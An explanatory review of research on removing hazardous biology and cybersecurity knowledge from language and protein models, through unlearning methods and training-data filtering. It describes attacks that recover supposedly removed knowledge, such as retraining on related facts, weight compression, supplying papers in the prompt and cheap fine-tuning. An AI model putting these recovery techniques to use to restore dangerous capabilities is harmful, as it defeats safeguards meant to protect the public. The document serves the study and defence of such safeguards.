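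The model had become better at telling questions about the forgotten material apart from questions it had never seen, whereas a model that had lost the facts should treat both the same way. When the researchers put a forgotten question next to one the model should have been able to answer, it often failed on that one too. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material acts as a signal to answer badly. This fits how gradient ascent works, since the method makes the output worse whenever certain text is in the prompt and does not require the stored fact to disappear.

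Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined individual neurons to test whether unlearning erases facts or hides them. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the support should shrink. With most of the methods they tried, the opposition grew by more than the support shrank, which suggests that these methods mainly suppressed the facts rather than erasing them.

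These measurements are approximate, because multiplying by a gradient estimates a neuron's effect without switching the neuron off, but other work is consistent with them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's hidden activations, and calls the result "an illusion of forgetting". *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly alter the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores, and barely change the minor ones. Some newer methods target these weaknesses.

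### How consistent the results are

Yang and colleagues also repeated the relearning test on two newer models with about 3 billion weights each, using facts about celebrities that the models had learned in pretraining. Before unlearning, the original Llama model scored 92% on the facts to be forgotten and the original Qwen model scored 79%. After unlearning, every model scored 0%. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after the models were retrained, either on other forgotten facts or on harmless examples of following instructions.

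| Unlearning method | Llama-3.2, other forgotten facts | Llama-3.2, harmless examples | Qwen-2.5, other forgotten facts | Qwen-2.5, harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 73% | 17% | 67% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 33% | 43% | 23% |
| NPO | 19% | 19% | 48% | 18% |
| RMU | 76% | 14% | 47% | 24% |

Yang and colleagues treat all of these increases as recovery, but they also take 33% as the score for random guessing, so only scores well above that are good evidence of recovery. By this standard, retraining on other forgotten facts restored a lot of knowledge in the Llama model after every method except NPO. In the Qwen model, it restored a lot after gradient ascent and a more modest amount after the other methods. Retraining on harmless examples clearly restored knowledge in only one case.

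Unlearning therefore often suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, but not always. The result depends on the method and also on the model, since NPO held up in Llama but did worse in Qwen. How the model learned the facts may matter most. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which would explain why gradient difference worked on the invented birth years but failed on historical dates. TOFU and similar benchmarks also teach models invented facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

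That explanation rests on a single dataset. In its first version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining brought the forgotten facts back. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates. Replacing those few entries reversed the conclusion, and most of the facts no longer came back after two of the three methods.

### When suppression is enough

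Safety doesn't always require removal. If a company hosts a model and doesn't let users retrain it, suppression that holds up against their prompts would protect the public about as well. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle but warn that robustness to prompts is hard to measure, because a method that withstands every known trick may fail against a new one.

Suppression gives much weaker protection when a model's weights are open. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that RMU did not address relearning in open models, and the standard methods still do not.

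A model that passes the relearning test could still contain the knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test is therefore more reliable for showing that knowledge was only suppressed than for showing that it was removed.

The relearning test also does not work for skills. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of an ability that can't easily be divided into independent parts, and they left out WMDP's skill-based questions for a similar reason. Their results are about isolated facts, which evidence from model internals suggests are the easiest kind of knowledge to separate. Since the standard methods usually fail to remove even these from pretrained models, there is little reason to expect them to remove a skill such as working out why an experiment failed.

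## Unlearning methods designed to withstand relearning

Several research groups have built unlearning methods meant to survive the relearning test. Most of them think earlier methods failed because they damaged parts of the model that dangerous and harmless knowledge share, which further training on related text repairs. A better method, on this view, would change only what is specific to the dangerous facts. These methods therefore also test whether dangerous knowledge is separable, because they can work only if some part of the model is specific to it.

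### Choosing weights one at a time

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, allowed a weight to change only where forgetting and retaining do not conflict. For every weight they computed two gradients, u for the unlearning objective and r for the retain set, and used

g = u if u and r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise

If the signs match, a step that makes the model worse on the forget set also makes it slightly better on the retain set. Suppose one weight helps a model with both bread and beer. Forgetting bread and training on text about beer would push the weight in opposite directions, so MUDMAN would not change it.

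MUDMAN is also designed to remove knowledge that unlearning has merely hidden. Sondej and colleagues suspect that gradients cannot locate a circuit once it is inactive. They therefore train a copy of the model on the forget set, which reactivates the circuit, and use the copy to compute the next unlearning step for the main model.

On models with up to about a billion weights, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method with the same aim, and the sign rule accounted for most of the gain. But in the discussion of *Unlearning Needs to Be More Selective Progress Report*, one of the researchers called the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions "underwhelming" and attributed the weak result mainly to the method's low selectivity. The biology text they used as the forget set also overlapped little with WMDP.

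### Excluding what facts have in common

The next method from the same researchers, described in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), selects directions in the activations instead of single weights. In their example, a model can become less likely to write "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing that fact, or by losing the meaning of "capital" or the ability to predict what should follow "is". When they computed the weight changes for unlearning this sentence in a small Llama model, the same changes affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

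This happens because the change one token makes to a table of weights in an MLP block is the product g aᵀ, where a is the list of input activations and g is the gradient at the output. For example, the activations for the French sentence might have length 10 along a direction for capital cities in general and 2 along a direction for France. The Spanish sentence might have the same 10 along the shared direction and 2 along a direction for Spain. The two lists would then have a similarity of 100/104, or 96%, so a change computed from one would strongly affect the other. The similarity would be zero without the shared direction.

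CIR removes the shared directions before it computes the change. If m is the average activation, scaled to length one, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions along which the activations vary most, then

a′ = a − (a·m)m

a″ = a′ − Σ (a′·vᵢ)vᵢ

CIR treats the gradients in the same way and updates the weights using what remains of both. Sondej and Yang combined CIR with MLP breaking, an objective that trains the MLP blocks until their outputs on the forget set no longer resemble the original ones.

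This procedure uses frequency as a substitute for relevance. Merullo and colleagues also separated common from rare structure, but their edit deleted rare knowledge of every kind. CIR uses its forget set to pick out the rare directions that matter for particular facts.

Sondej and Yang got the best results when they found the common directions from the hazardous sentences themselves. CIR therefore leaves intact whatever those sentences share. This suits the removal of separate facts, but it would also leave in place a skill that many hazardous texts rely on. Sondej and Yang acknowledge this problem for tendencies such as deceptiveness, and it probably applies to laboratory troubleshooting too.

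### How well CIR works

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts from WMDP. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. With the same limit, none of the other methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers allowed those methods a 3% rise in loss. Even so, CIR's reduction in accuracy after retraining was 80 times that of the next-best method in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These multiples overstate CIR's advantage because the other methods' reductions were tiny.

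*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, by a different team, reports results as ordinary percentages, which are clearer. The team used the same model and much the same questions. In the table, the first number in each pair is accuracy after unlearning, and the second is accuracy after retraining on other facts. Guessing gives about 25%. The minor-component method in the last row is the team's own.

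| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (biology run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 → 47.6 | 28.0 → 50.5 | 63.7 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and minor components | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.5 |

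MLP breaking with CIR left biology accuracy only a few points above chance after the attack and hardly affected MMLU. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can separate individual hazardous facts from the rest of an ordinary pretrained model. CIR helped RMU much less, so excluding shared directions works well only with a suitable unlearning objective.

The evidence has limits. Sondej and Yang reported results on 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and a fifth of those is only about 20 to 35 questions per subject. They chose questions with short answers and wrote three simple sentences about each. They say that covering both subjects properly would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that experts would have to write a dangerous collection of text to do it. Overall MMLU scores and loss on Wikipedia text can also miss damage to neighbouring subjects, as RMU's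 effect on ordinary virology showed.

Accuracy recovered more on cybersecurity than on biology, but retraining may have produced some of that gain by teaching the model to guess better rather than by restoring knowledge. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

Sondej and Yang also found a link between damage and recovery. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded WMDP accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack reversed most of the later drop in accuracy but generally did not raise accuracy above the recorded level. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models. But the link could explain why Deeb and Roger, who tolerated much more damage, found that nearly all the unlearned knowledge came back.

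### Why the shared directions come back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a mathematical account of why retraining restores the dominant directions, along which activations vary a lot, more easily than the minor ones. In the experiments, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the changes that standard unlearning had made along dominant directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along a direction that an attacker reverses is

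1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The team therefore removed the dominant directions from the unlearning objective. This step alone lowered accuracy after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on the two WMDP subjects, but adding it to MLP breaking with CIR produced the best results in the table. Removing random directions instead left accuracy after the attack at 37.6% in cybersecurity and 29.7% in biology, so the choice of direction mattered, though the difference in biology was only about three points.

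According to the formula, a small variance slows recovery but doesn't prevent it. With a hundred times as much retraining, the attacker would reverse 95% of the change along the minor direction as well. The team argues separately that this would fail in practice, because different training examples pull the minor directions in different ways and the pulls cancel out. That argument also relies on a simplified model of training.

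*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a successor to CIR, measured where attackers and unlearning methods change a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 most dominant directions on the biology forget set accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text. They corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and to words such as "the". Of the weight change within the directions studied, the share that fell in those 50 was 34% for a simulated attacker, 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect.

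RepSelect weakens the shared directions in proportion to their strength instead of deleting them. At equal damage to general text prediction, it lowered the probability of the forgotten answers after retraining 4 to 40 times as much as standard methods did. This held for three models, including a mixture-of-experts model, and for both facts and tendencies such as sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they think). The researchers now recommend finding the shared directions from the retain set, which is closer to the aim of protecting what harmless text needs.

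### Changes too small to survive rounding

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) quantifies a different failure, in which unlearned knowledge returns after the model is compressed to four bits per weight. Standard unlearning methods spread their changes over billions of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, these changes were between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between the 16 levels to which compression rounds each weight.

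Their argument relates the size of the changes to their number. If a developer accepts a rise of at most ε in the loss on harmless text and changes n weights, the typical change per weight can be no larger than about

√(2ε / nF)

where F measures how sensitive that loss is to the weights in question. With ε = 0.02, F = 1 and all 8 billion weights, the limit is about 0.000002, roughly 380 times too small to survive rounding. Changing fewer weights allows larger changes, but the developer would have to choose fewer than 0.001% of them to solve the problem this way.

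The MANSU method traces which MLP blocks contribute most to the hazardous answers and changes about 3% of the model's weights, all within those blocks. That is still far too many weights to satisfy the formula, so MANSU also enlarges any change that would be too small to survive compression. On Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by three points.

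The tracing was useful, since the model forgot less and its MMLU score fell by 13 points when Sadhu and colleagues instead changed a random set of weights of the same size. This goes against earlier findings that knowing where a fact is stored does little to help remove it, though the comparison used only one random set.

However, MANSU was poor at separating hazardous knowledge from related knowledge. Accuracy fell by 33 points on the WMDP biology questions that the model was supposed to forget, but also by 24 points on those it was supposed to keep. The model also still answered 43% of the hazardous questions correctly. The main experiments tested compression, not relearning, so they don't show whether MANSU would withstand an attacker who retrains the model.

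### A boundary between hazardous and harmless science

A method from October 2026 takes on the hardest form of separation, between questions that differ mainly in purpose. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the paired questions from ConceptGuard, such as checking a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes. He recorded the activations for the harmless half, found a set of directions V that captured 95% of their variation, and multiplied every weight change by

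P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. For any activation that lies entirely within V, P gives zero, so the weight change has no effect on it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% available for unlearning.

This shows that a model can be changed without affecting its answers to harmless questions, but it doesn't show that such changes can remove the hazardous knowledge. The results suggest that most of it can't be removed this way. In Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% and the model still answered all the harmless ones, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only dropped from about 49% to 48%. Another model, which hardly ever refused harmful requests before the edit, still hardly ever refused them afterwards. Ronchetti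 concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

Wherever WMDP accuracy fell substantially, general ability fell too. IBM's Granite-4.2-3B dropped from 38% to 28% on the cybersecurity questions and from 52% to 32% on MMLU. This could mean that dual-use security knowledge is entangled with general knowledge, but the method may also have edited the wrong components. It edited attention components in the last quarter of each network, whereas many researchers think models store facts mainly in MLP blocks.

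Accuracy did not recover during brief retraining, but this result means little. Unlearning had lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points, or some 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was almost nothing to recover.

### Copying the outputs into a new network

Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities, doesn't require finding the dangerous knowledge in the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained the student to copy a model that had already undergone unlearning.

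An experiment with small language models showed why changing a model's outputs isn't enough to prevent relearning. Researchers trained one model on English and Korean, and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean completely, but when retrained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself. The same thing happened in an arithmetic experiment where the model was meant to forget multiplication and division.

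An oracle isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues used models that had been through ordinary unlearning as teachers instead. Students trained to copy them also relearned much more slowly than the teachers did.

Hidden knowledge mostly doesn't transfer because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher suppresses its Korean, training on its outputs does little to build the mechanisms for Korean in the student. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers, connects this with work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. That happens only when both models start from the same weights, because only then does imitating the teacher's outputs also move the student towards the teacher's internal structure.

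The student does learn whatever the teacher's outputs still show, including its mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher produced by RMU was worse at addition and subtraction than the best teacher and retained more multiplication and division. Its student also resisted relearning less well. Distillation therefore makes the separation between wanted and unwanted knowledge last, but the unlearning step has to achieve that separation first. If the teacher has lost ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind, the student won't learn it either.

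Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. The student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

student weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Just 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels for dangerous text, because only the unlearning step uses them.

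These figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments, where the models were tiny and the unwanted skill was a large part of the training data. Results on WMDP were less favourable. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other robust methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, using only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on.

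Even with a saving of 20% to 40%, the cost for a large model is still very high. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning before that step would add little cost.

### No recovery in a test and no possible recovery

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that robust unlearning with little compute is probably impossible, because what looks like a single ability is spread through structure that many other abilities also use. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, seems to be a counterexample because it takes less than three seconds of computing per fact on one chip, but it was tested under different conditions. Lee and colleagues tested the removal of whole skills against an attacker who trains on the forgotten material itself, while Sondej and Yang tested the removal of isolated facts against an attacker who has only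 other facts. Both could be right if facts are separable and broad skills are not.

The other methods also faced different attacks, which makes their headline results hard to compare.

| Method | Largest model tested | Attempt to restore the knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUDMAN | About 1 billion weights | Retraining on related text | Less recovery than with TAR |
| CIR | 8 billion | Retraining on other hazardous facts | Little recovery in biology, more in cybersecurity |
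| CIR with minor components | 9 billion | Retraining on other hazardous facts | Gains of 4 to 6 points on WMDP in Llama-3.1-8B |
| RepSelect | 16 billion (mixture of experts) | Retraining, examples in the prompt, and an attack adapted to the method | Much less recovery than with standard methods |
| MANSU | 8 billion | Compression | No recovery, but much knowledge had remained |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | 4 billion | Short retraining, examples in the prompt | No recovery of a loss of about one point |
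| UNDO | 2 billion | Retraining on the forgotten material, in several forms | Slower relearning |

RepSelect was tested against the widest range of attacks. The most important was the one adapted to it, because the attacker knew how the method worked and still did no better than with ordinary retraining.

An unlearning method can seem to have removed knowledge under one relearning attack when a slightly different attack would recover it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided MMLU questions into three groups, unlearned them, and retrained the models on one or two groups to see whether accuracy on the others recovered. With a layered version of RMU, retraining on one group as multiple-choice questions brought accuracy on another to 30%, close to guessing. Replacing those questions with ordinary text about the same group brought it to 54%.

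None of the mathematical guarantees in these papers establishes that the weights no longer contain the facts. Sadhu and colleagues prove that certain weight changes survive rounding, and Ronchetti proves that certain harmless activations stay the same. A proposition in *RepSelect* gives a limit on how far an attacker's changes can overlap with the unlearning changes.

As in the image study, the useful comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because they had the English-only oracle. The equivalent for CIR would be a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained without the hazardous facts, which would be far too expensive for a single test.

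## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

When a model scores low after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone or only dormant. Data filtering avoids this uncertainty by leaving chosen material out before training begins. A developer can train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text, keep everything else the same, and compare them. If the filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge but does as well on other subjects, that knowledge can be separated in the data, regardless of how the other model stored it. Researchers can also use the filtered model as a baseline for judging methods that confine knowledge to removable parts of a network.

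Few groups have made this comparison, because it means training a new model from scratch for each version of the data.

### A filter with two stages

O'Brien and colleagues made the most thorough public attempt at this. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

Their filter first used the list of terms, which flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. They trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents. These included scientific papers labelled by experts, and copies of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

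The strong filter used only the list and removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it removed only documents that the classifier had not cleared, and replaced them with flagged but harmless ones. Both filters deliberately erred toward removing too much. With a much less cautious classifier setting, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, which is probably closer to the true share of text that contains the stand-in knowledge.

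### What the filtered models lost and kept

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so they made two stricter tests. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, by the probability the model assigns it, so the model can't compare the options. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

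| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when the answer options were not shown together. On multiple choice, it removed only 42% to 50% of their score above chance. The models may have inferred some answers from general biology, or they may have used tricks to eliminate wrong options. The difference between the two tests suggests that tricks explain at least part of the remaining score.

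General ability hardly changed. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one, so the small loss may come from removing harmless biology among the flagged documents. On one of the four general tests, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the score rose by seven points with the weak filter. Knowing less virology is unlikely to have caused that gain, so scores on a single test evidently vary by several points for other reasons.

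However, to check that the models still knew harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. The unlearning method RMU did the most damage to ordinary virology, which a vaccine researcher would want the model to keep. The experiment therefore shows that the stand-in knowledge is separable from biology in general, but doesn't show whether it is separable from virology.

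### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The test was demanding because the forget set includes papers that specialists had used to write WMDP's questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. In earlier research, safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

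Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. Similarly, training the image classifiers on harmless data revived dormant knowledge but did not produce it in a network that had never had it.

Some of the improvement after the attack may not have come from knowledge either. In a separate experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite the forget set with false information, hoping that training on it would make a model harder to correct later. Training on these false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, and genuine papers could have done the same.

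They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They therefore expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data, and point to the high cost of making WMDP. That comparison is imperfect because the forget set consists of published papers, which are much cheaper to collect than expert questions are to write. Detailed instructions for causing harm are presumably harder to find than the papers.

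Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or attempt a harmful request. If they are right, rare knowledge is easier to remove because there are only a few sources to filter out.

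### Reading what the model never learned

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They had never trained on most papers of this kind, so they must have learned to understand them from other text.

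This result supports both sides of the dispute over separability. Removing virology from the training data deprived the models of the facts and little else, so the facts were separable. But the models kept their skill at reading virology abstracts, which this method, at least, could not separate out.

Circuit breaking made up for this weakness. Models given both filtering and circuit breaking often failed the questions even with the answer in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the abstract.

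The weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one model without the dangerous material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could then use the material without the public having access to it.

### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability, which sounds larger than it is. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Guessing gives 25%, so the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by a third:

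(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Filtering therefore led the model to answer about three fewer questions correctly out of every hundred. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction is between about 28% and 39%. On the same scale, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the score on stricter multiple choice by 42%, though the questions and models were different.

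The unfiltered model's low score on questions about the dangerous material is a bigger limitation than the uncertainty, because the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that answers 80% of them correctly. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities, including performance on MMLU's natural science questions. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

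Chen and colleagues tested how well six kinds of classifier recognise harmful documents, using documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, with 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model, and in one version added Sonnet as a second step. That version failed, because the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model. They think real web pages may differ too much from the artificial documents, in which case a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter.

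### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping a whole document because a sentence or two is hazardous also discards useful text. An article about greenhouse vegetables, for example, might mention a disease only in passing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology.

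To find the medical tokens, the researchers used a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each with a description such as "references to health and medical information". They labelled a sample of text according to which tokens strongly activated medical features, then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it on all the training data. One version of the filter, called removal, replaced each medical token with a placeholder. Another, called loss masking, let the model see these tokens but did not train it to predict them.

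Token filtering was more precise than document filtering. Rathi and Radford tried settings that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently did less damage to performance on biology.

They express the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times less computing power an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on medical text. Suppose that the loss L of unfiltered models falls with computing power C as

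L = aC^(−γ)

where a and γ are positive constants. If a filtered model trained with the same computing power has a higher loss L′, then

slowdown = (L′ / L)^(1/γ)

For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. These numbers are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. If γ were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean one about 56% higher. The larger slowdown is also an extrapolation, because the computing power used to train the researchers' models varied only by a factor of about 100.

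Other tests confirm the loss of ability. The largest token-filtered models scored about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse on biology, and not noticeably worse on other subjects. A language model rated their written answers to common health questions lower on correctness by a factor of ten or more, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. We would expect the gap to narrow if the larger models were already rebuilding the knowledge that filtering removed, as some argue capable models will. But models this small can barely reason, so we can't tell from this result whether a model that can work through a problem for hours would rebuild it.

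### Refusals and retraining after token filtering

Lee, Han and Yun found that models refuse more precisely when they retain the knowledge they have to withhold. Rathi and Radford found nearly the opposite. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

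Their explanation is that a model only needs to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to learn to refuse. The token-filtered models could do that, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything it had never learned about, but would struggle to make it refuse one unfamiliar subject and discuss another.

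Document filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took three times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage may be larger for other subjects or with a stricter filter, but a developer can't assume that it always gives a tenfold improvement over unlearning.

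### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

Researchers have also tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids hidden from it, much as a language model predicts missing words. Scientists use these models to design proteins and study mutations. They are small, and their developers usually release the weights.

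Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

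Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. With the broadest filter, the 650-million-weight model's loss on viral proteins was 0.161 higher than the unfiltered model's, which corresponds to giving the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower. The narrowest filter removed far less data but still raised the loss by 0.102. Filtering changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

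The separation also grew with scale, as it had for text. One test measured the correlation between the models' ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best, and filtering made little difference for some other families.

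But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time for their largest model. At the same prices, restoring the model with 650 million weights would cost about $15, and the one with 150 million little more than a dollar. They suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. But it rose roughly in proportion to size between their two largest models, and if that continued, restoring a model a hundred times the size of their largest would cost several thousand dollars.

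An attacker may be able to restore some of the lost ability without the missing data. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of measurements, it closed 33%. The same fine-tuning helped the unfiltered model more, so the filter still had an effect. But some of the information a model needs about viral proteins is evidently available from other proteins.

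The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between model sizes. Their estimate of an attack's cost could be too high, because they tried only one kind of attack and cheaper ones may exist. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the work of finding the data, though they think this work is minor since most relevant sequences are public. None of their tests measures the ability to cause harm.

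### What remains inside a filtered model

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model with public weights, also filtered its training data, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses the dual-use risk of such models and developers' reliance on filtering to reduce it. The research behind the article introduced BioRiskEval, a framework for testing what filtered biological models can still do. Scale AI, which took part in the research, says that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

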